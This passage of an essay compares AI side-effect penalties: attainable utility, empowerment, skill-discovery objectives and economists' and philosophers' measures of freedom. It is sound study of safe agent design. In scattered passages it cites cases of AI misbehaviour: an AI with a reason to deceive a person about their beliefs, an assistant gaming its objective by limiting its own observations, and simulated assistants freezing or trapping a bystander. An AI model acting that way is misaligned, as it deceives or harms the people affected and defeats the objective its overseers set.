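Turner does set one condition on the representation. The ontology must not be absurd, as it would be if it treated everything as a single state, but it is fine as long as it can represent what one cares about. The fine and vase-only representations both meet this condition. They agree on the owner's own reward function, under which breaking the vase costs 1 and varnishing costs 0, and they give opposite rankings once the rewards are random. The condition is enough for Turner's account of why people find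 events impactful, which uses their actual values, but not for a penalty that replaces those values with random draws. (Krakovna later worked out formally when such a penalty stays the same from one representation to another.)

A commenter on the post, riceissa, saw a difficulty in building such a system. To work out its impact on people in Turner's sense, an AI would need a detailed understanding of their values and the ontology they use, and it was unclear what the theory would add once the AI had that understanding. Turner answered that the theory only describes why things matter to people and does not yet say what to implement. Another commenter, Matthew Barnett, thought that the auxiliary functions could be somewhat wrong without disaster, whereas a slightly wrong objective might be catastrophic. That is plausible if the errors are small, but a function that gives every dust pattern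 its own unrelated value differs greatly from the owner's.

John Wentworth raised a further problem in the same comments. People's utility depends on the variables in their own model of the world, and some of these don't correspond to anything real, as when someone cares about the happiness of ghosts. An AI that preserved this person's ability to believe that the ghosts are happy would have a reason to deceive the person, and it is unclear what preserving the ghosts' actual happiness would mean. Turner agreed that the formal definitions were not good enough to use as an explicit objective.

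### SafeLife

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tried AUP in SafeLife, which they say has billions of states, compared with dozens in the earlier gridworlds. SafeLife is a game based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells in which the number of live neighbours determines whether a cell lives, dies or comes to life. SafeLife adds an agent, walls, crates and cells of several colours. The agent can create or destroy cells next to it, and it can disturb a pattern just by coming close.

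The researchers could no longer draw a separate reward for every state, because learning the values of such reward functions would have taken far too much data. Instead, the agent spent its first 100,000 steps acting at random and collecting images of the game. The researchers used these images to train an autoencoder, which consists of an encoder network that compresses an image and a second network that reconstructs it. The encoder compressed each image to a single number, which served as the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning how much of this reward it could attain, and another 3.9 million learning the task with the AUP penalty.

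The random rewards used in 2020 therefore differed from independent draws, which give unrelated rewards to two nearly identical screens. An encoder that has learned to compress images will tend to give similar numbers to similar screens, so moving one stray cell should normally change the reward little. The researchers had also coarsened the images beforehand by averaging neighbouring pixels and converting colours to brightness.

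A second version left out the autoencoder. It gave each pixel of the coarsened image a random weight and used the weighted sum as the reward, much as in Turner's pixel example. The researchers called this a random projection.

They compared both versions with an unpenalized agent trained by the same algorithm, PPO. The agent earned reward for maintaining grey cells on blue tiles in the "append" tasks and for removing red cells in the "prune" task. The table gives side effects as a share of those the unpenalized agent caused.

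| Task | Learned encoder | Random projection |
|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy | 28% | Slight reduction |
| prune-still-easy | About 75% | About the same as without a penalty |
| append-still (more green cells) | 63% | Slightly more than with the encoder |
| append-spawn (yellow cells appear at random) | 39% | 52% |

The agent with the encoder also earned 111% of the unpenalized agent's task reward on append-spawn, but it earned less than the unpenalized agent on append-still.

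The append-spawn result is the best evidence that AUP can ignore irrelevant details, since the yellow cells keep appearing whatever the agent does. The researchers also trained an agent with a simpler penalty, which grew with the number of cells that differed from their starting values. This agent did well on side effects in the three tasks without spawning cells, though it earned less task reward than AUP. On append-spawn, it wandered and usually earned no reward. AUP compares acting with doing nothing at each step, so changes that would have happened anyway cancel out. But the result does not resolve Krakovna's objection to random utility functions, because the SafeLife experiments did not use independent rewards for each state.

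The rewards in the table's two columns came from the same coarsened images, and neither used information about which cells people wanted to keep, but the encoder protected much more on append-still-easy. A referee for NeurIPS (2020), which published its reviews alongside the paper, concluded that the choice of auxiliary rewards seems to matter. The researchers suggest that the encoder gives the reward more structure than a random projection does.

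### The number of latent dimensions

The researchers also varied how many numbers the encoder could use to describe a screen, trying 1, 4, 16 and 64 on append-still-easy. With more than one, they drew a random weight for each number and took the weighted sum as the auxiliary reward. They combined each setting with training on 8, 16 or 32 levels, or on a new level in every episode.

Side effects mostly increased with the number of dimensions. Richer encodings may have led the penalty to track things that do not matter, just as a more detailed description of the room raises the share of the dust, but the experiment can't establish this. Turner and colleagues gave every auxiliary reward the same million steps of training, and in their data, rewards based on more dimensions were harder to learn. This presumably made the agent's estimates of what it could attain worse, and a penalty computed from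 bad estimates can fail whatever the encoding contains. One of the NeurIPS referees wrote that this makes it impossible to separate the effect of the extra dimensions from that of the approximation errors. A cleaner test would use an environment small enough to compute the values exactly, and add irrelevant variables one at a time.

The trend had exceptions. When every episode took place in a new level, 16 dimensions reduced side effects substantially without reducing the task reward. With a single dimension, the task reward fell as the number of levels rose, and the researchers suspect one number was too little to describe so many levels. In every training condition, even AUP's worst setting caused fewer side effects than no penalty.

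It is also unclear why one auxiliary function worked well in SafeLife while four or eight did worse, since adding auxiliary functions had reduced side effects in the gridworlds. In his summary of the experiments, also titled *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner lists the success of a single latent dimension among the open questions, since more features should have made the reward easier to learn. He also reports a lot of variance between the sets of randomly generated levels.

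All the side-effect figures come from one score, which covers only green cells. It compares the arrangement of green cells at the end of an episode with the one that would have resulted without the agent, and disturbing a green pattern typically adds about 4. The task rewards ignore green cells, so the score measures damage outside the task. But SafeLife's designers decided that green patterns were worth keeping, and an agent that rearranged every crate and yellow cell would get a perfect score as long as it left the green ones alone. The experiments therefore show that a penalty with no information about green cells can protect them, but not how much of the penalty came from green cells and how much from everything else on the screen. In the room, the number of dust patterns changes this division.

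### Later work on attainable utility

By 2021, Turner expected less of the method. On AXRP, Turner described the amount of impact an AI is allowed to have as a knob, and expected competition between companies to lead someone to turn it too far, even if the impact measure were right. In a note added later to the summary of the SafeLife work, Turner also calls it a misconception to treat reward functions as specifying an agent's goals. In Turner's view, reward changes the agent during training but need not become what the agent pursues.

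Turner's 2022 dissertation restates the side-effect problem as a game between a human and an AI. The AI does not know its objective until the human communicates it, and in the meantime it maximizes its expected performance over a range of plausible objectives. Requiring objectives to be plausible is stricter than choosing them at random. A designer who followed this requirement would give hardly any weight to an objective that demands one exact dust pattern, but would have to know enough about people to recognize it as implausible.

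Others have changed whose abilities the penalty measures. *Be Considerate* (2021) notes that AUP considers only the agent's own ability to optimize the auxiliary functions, and compares it with approaches that consider other agents in the environment. A measure that includes other agents could count the owner's loss when the robot locks the door.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* replaces AUP's value estimates with scores that may come from smaller language models, so an action's penalty depends on which differences those models score.

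## Empowerment and the choice of what to sense

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions influence what a sensor later registers. It doesn't require the list of states used in relative reachability or the reward functions used in attainable utility. However, someone still has to choose the sensor, and in the room with the vase, that choice again reverses the ranking of the two acts.

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, illustrate it with a corkscrew, which most people would say is better to have than not, even with no bottle to open today. Empowerment is meant to capture this kind of preparedness without reference to any particular task.

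### The formula, and the room in bits

The formula comes from the theory of communication, where the capacity of a channel is the most information that a sender can reliably get through it. Here the agent's actions A are the signal, and the later sensor reading S is what arrives:

E = max over p(a) of I(A; S), where I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

H(S) is the entropy of the sensor reading, meaning its uncertainty in bits before the agent's action is known. H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. The difference is the mutual information, I(A; S). Empowerment is the maximum of I(A; S) over all probability distributions p(a) with which the agent might choose its actions, so it describes what the agent could do rather than what it will do. A can also be a sequence of actions, with the sensor read at the end.

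In a deterministic world, each sequence of actions leads to exactly one reading, so H(S | A) is 0. H(S) is largest when every reachable reading is equally likely. Empowerment is then the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable readings the agent can produce. In a 10 × 10 maze that Salge and colleagues describe, five-step empowerment ranges from 3.46 bits in the most confined squares to 5.52 bits in the most central ones. These values correspond to 11 and about 46 reachable squares.

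For the room, assume that the robot has enough steps to bring about any state that is still open.

| Representation | At the start | After act A: break the vase | After act B: varnish the floor | Greater loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | 4 bits | 3 bits | 1 bit | Varnish |
| Vase only | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit | Vase |
| Dust only | 3 bits | 3 bits | 0 bits | Varnish |

The rankings are the same as before, but irrelevant detail affects the numbers differently. Because empowerment is a logarithm, the contributions of independent variables add up, so the 4 bits at the start consist of 1 for the vase and 3 for the dust. Breaking the vase therefore reduces empowerment by 1 bit however many dust patterns there are, whereas the loss measured with random rewards shrinks towards 0 as the number of patterns grows. Varnishing reduces empowerment by log₂ n bits for n patterns, which has no upper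 limit and is about 10 bits for a thousand patterns and 20 for a million.

The number of steps matters too. Suppose the sensor distinguishes nine arrangements of the shards, and the robot can turn any of them into any other in one move. In one move, a robot with an intact vase can either leave it alone or break it, which gives an empowerment of 1 bit. With a broken vase it can produce nine outcomes, or 3.17 bits, so a robot that maximized its one-step empowerment would break the vase.

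### What the sensor covers

Klyubin and colleagues isolated the effect of the sensor in an experiment that Salge and colleagues recount. An agent moves around a grid with a box in the middle. If the agent can push the box but senses only its own position, its empowerment is the same everywhere, as if there were no box. If it also senses the box's position, its empowerment is higher near the box, because routes that end on the same square can leave the box in different places. The agent can do the same things in both versions. If the box cannot move, sensing it makes no difference to the agent's empowerment.

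Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, write the choice down explicitly, as a matrix C:

Y = C X

X is a list of numbers that describes the full state, and the matrix C selects what the agent senses, Y, from it. Empowerment is the channel capacity from the agent's actions to Y. The room's state fits into four binary numbers, one for the vase and three for the eight dust patterns. If C is the single row (1, 0, 0, 0), the sensor reads only the vase. If C has three rows that pick out the other three numbers, the sensor reads only the dust. If C is the identity matrix, the sensor reads everything, which is the fine representation. The formula gives no reason to prefer one matrix over another, but anyone can see from C what the sensor omits.

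In Shah and colleagues' main experiment, 125 simulated agents move in a flock, and each agent senses only its own heading. When every agent maximizes its own empowerment, the flock splits into two streams moving in opposite directions. The paper contrasts this with a 2019 study by Henry Charlesworth and Matthew Turner (not the Turner of attainable utility), in which agents maximized the number of different views they could reach through a simple retina, and flew together in the same direction. Shah and colleagues conclude that the precise choice of sensors matters. That is plausible, but the two studies also differ in how the agents move and choose their actions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the sensor as the box experiment does.

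A sensor can also be too fine to be useful. Salge and colleagues imagine an agent that senses every action it has taken. Each sequence of actions then produces a different reading, so empowerment is the logarithm of the number of sequences and is the same everywhere. If the robot in the room kept such a log and chose among four actions at each of ten steps, its empowerment would be 20 bits at the start and would still be 20 bits after it broke the vase or varnished the floor.

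### Noise sets the resolution

The vase in the room is either intact or broken, so we can ignore how precisely the sensor reads it. Most physical quantities, however, vary continuously. A real number can store unlimited information, so if an agent can set and read a quantity exactly, the capacity is infinite. Salge and colleagues point out that noise keeps the capacity finite in real systems, but a simulation has no natural noise level, so its designer must add one. Shah and colleagues add observation noise for this reason.

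The noise then determines which situations count as different. Suppose a robot can slide a vase anywhere along a one-metre shelf and a ball of dust anywhere along a one-metre strip of floor. If the sensor locates the vase to within 10 centimetres and the dust to within a millimetre, it can distinguish about 10 positions for the vase and 1,000 for the dust. Gluing the vase down then reduces empowerment by about 3.3 bits, and gluing the dust down reduces it by about 10. Swapping the two noise levels swaps these reductions, although the sensor covers both objects either way.

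Dividing the range into intervals also makes empowerment finite, but Salge and colleagues show that it can make equivalent positions appear to differ in empowerment. Their agent moves along a line in steps of 0.2, and the designer rounds its position to the nearest whole number. A step from 1.5 can give a rounded position of 1 or 2, so the agent seems to have a choice, while a step from 1.0 gives 1 in either direction. This difference comes only from where the intervals begin, since the line is the same everywhere.

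*C-STEP* (Daubt and Redder, 2026) avoids noise by redefining empowerment, for a vehicle that moves deterministically, as the logarithm of the volume of states it can reach in a given time without a collision. The method multiplies an ordinary navigation reward by a version of this quantity. In 100 simulated courses, a drone trained with the most cautious setting succeeded 99% of the time, compared with 82% for one trained on the navigation reward alone.

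A volume still depends on the coordinates. Measuring in centimetres instead of metres adds the same constant everywhere and doesn't change any ranking, but a nonlinear scale enlarges some regions relative to others. The definition also covers the whole state, including velocity, while the algorithm estimates the volume from only the positions where the trajectories end. Using only position is again a choice of sensor, and a sensible one for avoiding walls.

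### The same number of different outcomes

Empowerment depends on how many outcomes an agent can bring about and how reliably, but not on which outcomes they are. Krakovna and colleagues raised this objection in 2018. If an agent replaces the sushi on a conveyor belt with a vase, the agent's empowerment can stay the same, so a penalty for lost empowerment would not apply.

Suppose the room also has a lamp that is stuck off and that the robot cannot repair. The robot permanently breaks the vase, and then an electrician repairs the lamp. Before these changes, the robot could reach two vase conditions and eight dust patterns with the lamp off, or 16 states. Afterwards, it can reach two lamp settings and eight dust patterns with the vase broken, again 16 states. Its empowerment is 4 bits both times, but relative reachability, with the starting state as its baseline, would count 8 of the 32 states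 as lost.

The trade can be far worse for a person the agent is supposed to help. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) constructs a case in which a robot has to choose between two ways of helping someone who has one of four possible goals and three steps in which to act. The robot can either unlock a board of seven switches unrelated to the goals and block the goals, or freeze the switches and let the person reach any goal they like.

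With the board, the person can flip one of the seven switches or do nothing at each of three steps, which gives 8³ = 512 distinguishable histories, or 9 bits. With the goals unlocked, they can go to one of four goals at one of the three steps, or not go at all, which gives 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximizes the person's empowerment therefore gives them the board, and they can attain none of their goals. Adding switches or steps widens the gap without limit.

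Ruiz-Serra and colleagues attribute this to human goals being few and coarse compared with the environments in which people pursue them. For example, people care whether a room is clean, not where each dust particle lies. A sensor that read only the four goals would reverse the result, since the board would then be worth 0 bits, but building that sensor requires knowing the possible goals. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, which starts from possible goals, likewise criticizes channel capacity for leaving out whether people attain them.

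### Assistants that empower a person

Despite such cases, several groups have trained assistants to increase a person's empowerment. The formula uses the person's actions instead of the machine's, and the assistant does not have to infer what the person wants.

Calculating a maximum over everything a person might do is difficult, so *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) uses "effective empowerment", I(a; s⁺ | s). This is the mutual information between the person's next action a and the state s⁺ a random number of steps later, given the current state s and how the person actually behaves.

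This removes part of the dust problem. If a person never moves the dust, their actions carry no information about it, and varnishing the floor does not reduce their effective empowerment. But the same is true of a vase they have not yet touched, even if they mean to put flowers in it next week. Someone whose next action is completely predictable from the state has an effective empowerment of 0, however many other things they could do.

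The method learns three representations: one of the present state with the actions of both the person and the assistant, one of the present state with only the assistant's action, and one of a future state. Training pulls the first two towards the representations of futures that followed and away from those of other futures. The difference between how well the first two match a given future then estimates how much more likely the person's action made that future, and the assistant receives this estimate as its reward. Representations trained this way can omit what the person does not influence, but nothing in the training leads them to omit things that the person influences but does not care about.

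Myers and colleagues tested the method on two kinds of environment, both with simulated people:

- In a gridworld, the person walks to a goal while the assistant moves blocks. With two blocks, the method did about as well as an earlier one by Du and colleagues, which measures how widely the final states of random trials vary. With five or more blocks it did much better, and the earlier method fell below an assistant that acted at random.
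- In Overcooked, a cooking game, the assistant saw images of the kitchen. In a cramped kitchen its team scored 91.3, compared with 69.3 for a random assistant and 5.1 for the method by Du and colleagues. In a ring-shaped kitchen the scores were 8.4, 6.0 and 5.7.

The state was the board in one case and the game screen in the other, and both contain little that is irrelevant to the task. Myers and colleagues also assume that the person and the assistant share one state space, and they warn that an assistant that can restrict its own observations might game the objective.

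They also prove that, for a long enough horizon, high effective empowerment guarantees the person a certain average reward. The average is over reward functions drawn at random, each of which assigns a separate value to every state. As with attainable utility, most such functions for the fine room depend largely on the dust, so we can infer little from the guarantee about the owner of the vase.

The formula also doesn't specify whose actions to count. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed a user, a bystander and an assistant on a 5 × 5 grid with boxes and walls. The state consisted of everyone's positions, the boxes and the goals, and they calculated empowerment over three steps. They generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four sets of abilities, and trained assistants either to maximize the user's effective empowerment or to infer the user's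 goal and help with it. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander ended up with less empowerment than under an assistant that acted at random.

| What the assistant can do | Maximizes the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

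In one layout, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and stayed on the goal square for the rest of the episode. Assistants that inferred goals froze the bystander whenever it moved near the user. Assistants that maximized empowerment had less reason to freeze it, probably because their calculation already assumed that the bystander moved at random. In some cases, the assistant failed to help. A bystander that started trapped in a corner stayed there, whereas an assistant that acted at random sometimes moved the box by accident.

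Yang and colleagues then tried maximizing the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original objective had disempowered the bystander, this raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user collected less reward. Empowerment here measures only influence over squares and boxes, so an assistant that protected the bystander perfectly by this measure could still destroy anything the grid does not represent.

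### Program text as the state

Language-model assistants need a different representation of the state. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a coding assistant, using the text of the program so far as the state. The assistant suggests a continuation, which the programmer accepts or rejects before typing more.

Their method uses the fact that the mutual information between a programmer's next token (a word or piece of a word) and the later text cannot exceed the entropy of that token. If a language model can predict the next stretch of code with high confidence, the programmer has little influence to lose by not writing it. Ellis and colleagues took solutions to 4,138 programming problems, cut each one off at a random point, and trained the assistant to continue only for as long as the text stayed predictable. The assistant learns to fill in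 routine code and to stop where the programmer has a decision to make.

In simulations with another language model as the programmer, this method raised the success rate on hard problems by an average of 192% over an assistant trained by ordinary imitation. In a double-blind study, 18 people compared the new assistant with an untrained model whose suggestions stopped at 20 tokens. They preferred the new assistant 78% of the time. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, against 6.2% of the other model's, and later deleted fewer of the characters they had accepted. The difference in how relevant they found the suggestions was not statistically significant.

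The new assistant's suggestions were also only about half as long, which may explain part of the preference. Length probably doesn't explain all of it, because in the simulations a model limited to ten tokens had similar acceptance rates in some comparisons but produced fewer correct programs.

With text as the state, two programs that do exactly the same thing count as different outcomes if a variable has a different name. An arbitrary name can be harder to predict than the choice between two algorithms, and the method would then rank the name as the more important decision. The damage is limited because the inequality holds in only one direction. Predictable text is never an important choice by this measure, but unpredictable text may be a trivial one, so the mistake usually makes the assistant stop too early and the programmer types a name. A penalty for lost empowerment would do more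 harm, because it would apply to the name as it does to the dust.

### Trivial differences in skill discovery

Research on skill discovery has used mutual information on a larger scale. An agent without a task learns a set of behaviours, called skills, each with a label z. A typical objective, which *COLLIE* (2026) describes as a measure of empowerment, is the mutual information I(s; z) between the skill and the states the agent visits. It is high when an observer can tell from the state which skill the agent is using.

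An agent with eight equally likely skills can score at most log₂ 8, or 3 bits. A robot that holds its arm at eight slightly different angles scores all 3, and so does one that walks, jumps and climbs. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) notes that minor differences can fully maximize the objective, as long as the program that guesses the skill can detect them. *METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) reports that these methods often end up with simple, static behaviours that cover few states. The agents learned minor differences because those were the easiest to produce.

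METRA adds a distance between states, defined as the smallest number of steps needed to get from one to the other. It learns an encoding φ that maps each state to a point in a small space, and it requires that a single step never move the point by more than 1. Each skill z is a direction in that space, and the agent's reward for going from s to s′ is (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z, so it must travel far in that direction to earn a large total reward. Park and colleagues report that METRA was the first method of this kind to discover varied ways of moving for a simulated four-legged robot and a humanoid from camera images alone.

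METRA describes the distance in steps between two states as invariant to the state representation. The distance is the same whether a program receives coordinates or pixels, provided that both distinguish the same situations, but it changes if a designer merges situations, since merged states are no distance apart. The distance also measures effort, not importance. Breaking a vase takes one step, so the intact and the broken vase can never be more than 1 apart in METRA's encoding, even though no number of steps leads back. If sweeping dust from one pattern into another takes fifty steps, those two patterns can be up to 50 apart.

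Other methods use language to measure the distance between states. *Language Guided Skill Discovery* (Rho et al., 2024) uses a language model to describe states in words and rewards the agent for reaching states whose descriptions differ in meaning. In tests with a robot arm, this produced more diverse skills than five earlier methods. A model that described every dust pattern as "some dust on the floor" would put all eight at the same point, but it would put "an intact vase" and "a broken vase" some distance apart. If its descriptions left out the vase, the intact and broken states would also be at the same point.

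*Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) compares methods by having a model describe videos of each skill and measuring how far apart the descriptions are. On two simulated robots, skills learned with guidance from games scored about twice as high as those from the best of three earlier methods, including METRA, and on a third robot they scored 28% higher. The score depends on what the model includes in its descriptions. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) instead has people label what the agent is doing, for example as running, walking or jumping. A predictor trained on these labels rewards the agent for skills that people would find relevant.

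## Counting goals and attributes instead of states

Measures that give every distinguishable outcome the same weight treat eight dust patterns as eight options. Economists ran into this problem when they tried to rank sets of options by how much freedom of choice they give a person. Some began to count attributes instead of options, and Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham similarly count people's possible goals. Unlike a count of states, a count of goals can reflect that any dust pattern will do, but only if someone leaves the dust patterns off the list of goals. Counting every possible goal ranks the two acts in the room exactly as counting fine-grained states does.

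### Three axioms that lead to simple counting

In welfare economics, an opportunity set is a set of options from which a person may choose one. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, ask how to rank such sets by the freedom they offer, and they start from three axioms:

- Indifference between no-choice situations: any two sets with a single option each offer the same freedom.
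- Strict monotonicity: two different options offer more freedom than one of them alone.
- Independence: adding the same new option to two sets never changes which of them offers more freedom.

They prove that only one transitive ranking satisfies all three, the ranking by number of options. A small case shows how the proof works. Someone who can only take the train and someone who can only drive a red car have one option each, so the first axiom makes them equally free. If both also get a blue car, they are still equally free by independence, so a train and a blue car offer as much freedom as a red car and a blue car. By monotonicity, two options offer more freedom than one, and repeating these steps settles every comparison between larger sets.

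Most people would reject the result about the cars. The first person can choose how to travel, while the second can choose only a colour. The weak point is the independence axiom, which ignores how the new option relates to the ones already there. Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice*, quotes Pattanaik and Xu's own explanation, which is that their framework contains no information about how similar the alternatives are. (The first axiom is open to doubt too. A person who has to spend the day in a cell and a person who has to spend it at home both have one option.)

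Relative reachability has the same weakness. The dust patterns in the room are like cars in eight colours.

Pattanaik and Xu added the missing information in 2000. According to Nehring and Puppe's *Diversity*, their method starts with someone deciding whether the two options in each pair are similar. That person then sorts the options into as few groups as possible, with all the options in a group similar to one another. The number of groups measures the diversity of the set. The red car and the blue car form one group, and the train and the blue car form two.

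If two fine states of the room count as similar when the vase is in the same condition, the 16 states form two groups at the start, one after the robot breaks the vase, and two after it varnishes the floor. If they count as similar when the dust lies in the same pattern, there are eight groups at the start, eight after the robot breaks the vase, and one after it varnishes the floor. The state space is the same in both cases, so changing the judgement of similarity is enough to reverse the ranking of the two actions.

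A yes-or-no judgement also leaves out degrees of similarity. In 1992, the economist Martin Weitzman proposed using distances instead. His method adds the options one at a time, and each contributes its distance from the nearest option already included. However, the total can depend on the order. Suppose a vase can stand at 0, 1 or 2 metres along a shelf. Adding the positions from left to right gives 1 + 1 = 2 metres, while adding the two ends first and the middle last gives 2 + 1 = 3. Weitzman showed that the order makes no difference only if, among any three options, the two largest distances are equal. Distances between species in an evolutionary tree have this property.

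### Traffic lights and religion

Whoever decides which options are similar is also deciding which differences matter. Philosophers disagree about whether a measure of freedom can avoid such decisions.

Charles Taylor argued in *What's wrong with negative liberty* (2012, first published in 1979) that freedom cannot be measured by counting the acts nobody prevents. He compares Britain with communist Albania, which had abolished religion but had few traffic lights. Traffic lights stop a Londoner many times a day, probably far more often than a ban on public worship would stop a believer in Tirana. If only the number of unprevented acts mattered, one could defend Albania as the freer country. Taylor finds this absurd, because religion is central to many people's lives and a short wait at a junction is trivial. On this view, comparing how free two people are requires judging how significant their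 purposes are.

Ian Carter defends counting in *A Measure of Freedom* (1999). He argues that freedom has value apart from the value of any specific option, partly because people don't know what they will later want or discover. Krakovna's argument for keeping unknown future tasks possible is similar. To count without judging significance, Carter describes actions physically, as movements through equal-sized regions of space and time, and counts the combinations of actions open to a person.

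We need to count combinations of actions because most laws do not make the actions they forbid physically impossible, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) explains. A driver with only 50 pounds can still park illegally or spend the money on dinner, but a 50-pound parking fine prevents them from doing both.

Counting combinations also weakens Taylor's example. A red light stops a driver for a minute. A believer imprisoned by the police for worshipping loses most of what they could have done over the following years, so Carter's method may well rank Albania as less free. But this reply works only because a prison sentence affects what someone can do across a great deal of space and time, which a broken vase does not. A purely physical description of the room would be nearly as detailed as the fine representation, or more detailed, and varnishing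 the floor would remove more combinations than breaking the vase.

Carter could accept this. The theory measures how much freedom the owner has, and the owner can regret losing a vase more than a larger loss of freedom. The designer of a side-effect penalty cannot make the same distinction, because the agent avoids whatever the penalty measures.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also raises a difficulty for Taylor's side. Once someone weights options by importance, it is unclear what "overall freedom" adds to the idea that people should have the particular freedoms that are valuable. Ronald Dworkin and, in later work, John Rawls accept that it adds nothing. They treat talk of equal or maximal liberty as shorthand for a list of specific liberties, chosen on other grounds. The commenter riceissa had a similar doubt about attainable utility.

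### Weights on attributes

In *A Theory of Diversity*, Nehring and Puppe (2002) propose a formula that explicitly includes judgements of significance. They began by asking how to value the diversity of a set of species, but the formula applies to options of any kind, and they note that one can also read it as a measure of option value.

An attribute, in their sense, is identical to the set of options that have it. For example, "is a car" is the set that contains the blue car and the red car. Each attribute A has a weight λ_A, which is zero or positive. The value of a set S is the total weight of all attributes that at least one member of S has:

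v(S) = Σ λ_A, summed over all A for which A ∩ S is not empty

Each attribute counts once, however many members of S have it. Suppose "is a train" and "is a car" each have weight 1, and "is blue" and "is red" each have weight 0.1. If the train is neither blue nor red, the train and a blue car are together worth 1 + 1 + 0.1 = 2.1, while a blue car and a red car are together worth 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.2. In general, the more options a set contains, the less another option can add, because the set already has more of that option's attributes.

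Nehring and Puppe illustrate this with whales, rhinos and sharks. If "is a mammal" is the only attribute that any two of them share, whales and sharks together are worth the sum of their separate values. Whales and rhinos together are worth less than the sum of their separate values, by the weight of "is a mammal".

Simple counting is a special case that gives a weight of 1 to each attribute only one option has and 0 to every attribute that several options share. Nehring and Puppe also show that the values of all the sets determine the weights uniquely. Anyone who simply counts options therefore gives "is a car" a weight of 0, even if unintentionally.

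The formula can rank the two acts in the room correctly even with the fine representation. It does so if "vase intact", a set of eight fine states, and "vase broken", the set of the other eight, each have weight 1 and everything else has weight 0. The reachable states are then worth 2 at the start, 1 after the robot breaks the vase and 2 after it varnishes the floor. Weighting each state separately in relative reachability could not produce this result, but weighting attributes can, because an attribute is a set of states.

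Weighting every attribute quickly becomes impractical, because any non-empty set of options is a possible attribute. With n options there are 2ⁿ − 1 such sets, so three species have 7 possible attributes and the 16 fine states have 65,535, too many to weight one by one. Nehring and Puppe therefore look for orderly families of attributes. They argue that if "is a mammal" and "lives in the ocean" are relevant, so is "is a mammal and lives in the ocean", but "is a mammal or lives in the ocean" is artificial. When several variables describe the options, they suggest allowing only attributes that restrict each variable separately, such as "vase intact, and dust in pattern 3 or 4".

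For the room, this leaves (2² − 1) × (2⁸ − 1) = 765 attributes. Of these, 510 remain after the robot breaks the vase and 384 after it varnishes the floor, so varnishing is still the greater loss if all attributes have the same weight. The restriction removes artificial attributes, but nearly all of the 765 distinguish between dust patterns. It also relies on the vase and the dust being the right variables.

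Nehring and Puppe criticize entropy-based measures of diversity because these treat any two individuals as either completely identical or completely different. They say the results are quite arbitrary because they depend on how the user partitions individuals into types. Empowerment is also based on entropy, and choosing a sensor means choosing such a partition.

### Heitzig and Potham's measure of human power

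Heitzig and Potham measure how many different goals a person can attain. They introduced the measure in 2025 and revised it in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. An AI system that empowers people in this sense forms no belief about which goals they actually have.

A goal g is a set of states, and a person attains it as soon as the world is in any of them. The goal "vase intact" contains all eight fine states with an intact vase.

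The person's capability to attain a goal g, written C, is 1 if the present state already belongs to g. Otherwise, it is the average capability in the next state multiplied by γ, a discount factor slightly below 1. If the person is certain to attain the goal in three steps, C is γ³, and if they can never attain it, C is 0. The average is based on how a model predicts someone with that goal would behave, including their mistakes, habits and expectations about other people.

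The person's power, in bits, is then

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ, summed over all goals g in the goal set

The exponent ζ is greater than 1 so that reliable goals count for more than uncertain ones, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. A person who can attain any of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits, so two such goals give 1 bit. With ζ = 2, someone with four goals and only a 50% chance of attaining whichever one they choose has log₂(4 × 1/4) = 0 bits. Empowerment is also measured in bits, but it is the capacity of a channel and involves no goals.

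*A Fair Objective* derives the formula from seven axioms, and the first three closely resemble those of Pattanaik and Xu. Under these three, power depends only on how attainable the goals are, not on their content, and it rises whenever a goal becomes more attainable. A goal that is equally attainable in two states doesn't affect which one gives the person more power. The other axioms determine the exponent and the logarithm. As this resemblance suggests, the formula reduces to counting when every goal is either certain or impossible. The objection about near-duplicates also applies to it, because the goal of having the dust in pattern 3 counts as much as the goal of keeping the vase.

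In that case, the sum inside the logarithm is also Nehring and Puppe's formula with equal weights. Suppose the person can bring about every state in a set S for certain and no state outside it, and there is no discounting. C(g) is then 1 if g contains at least one state in S, and 0 otherwise. Raising 1 or 0 to the power ζ doesn't change it, so the sum is the number of goals that overlap with S. This number equals v(S) if every listed goal has weight 1 and every other set of states has weight 0, so whoever draws up the list of goals also sets the weights.

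The model of human behaviour does limit how many options are worth offering. *A Fair Objective* considers a robot that decides how many options to offer someone who chooses with some randomness. Each option leads to a different goal, and the more options there are, the less likely the person is to pick the one they want. The best number is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how reliably the person chooses. With β = 3 and ζ = 2, that is about 19 options, which give the person 2.4 bits, while a thousand would give them −1.4 bits. This limit keeps a robot from overwhelming people with choices, but it doesn't depend on what the options are, so 19 dust patterns would score as well as 19 careers.

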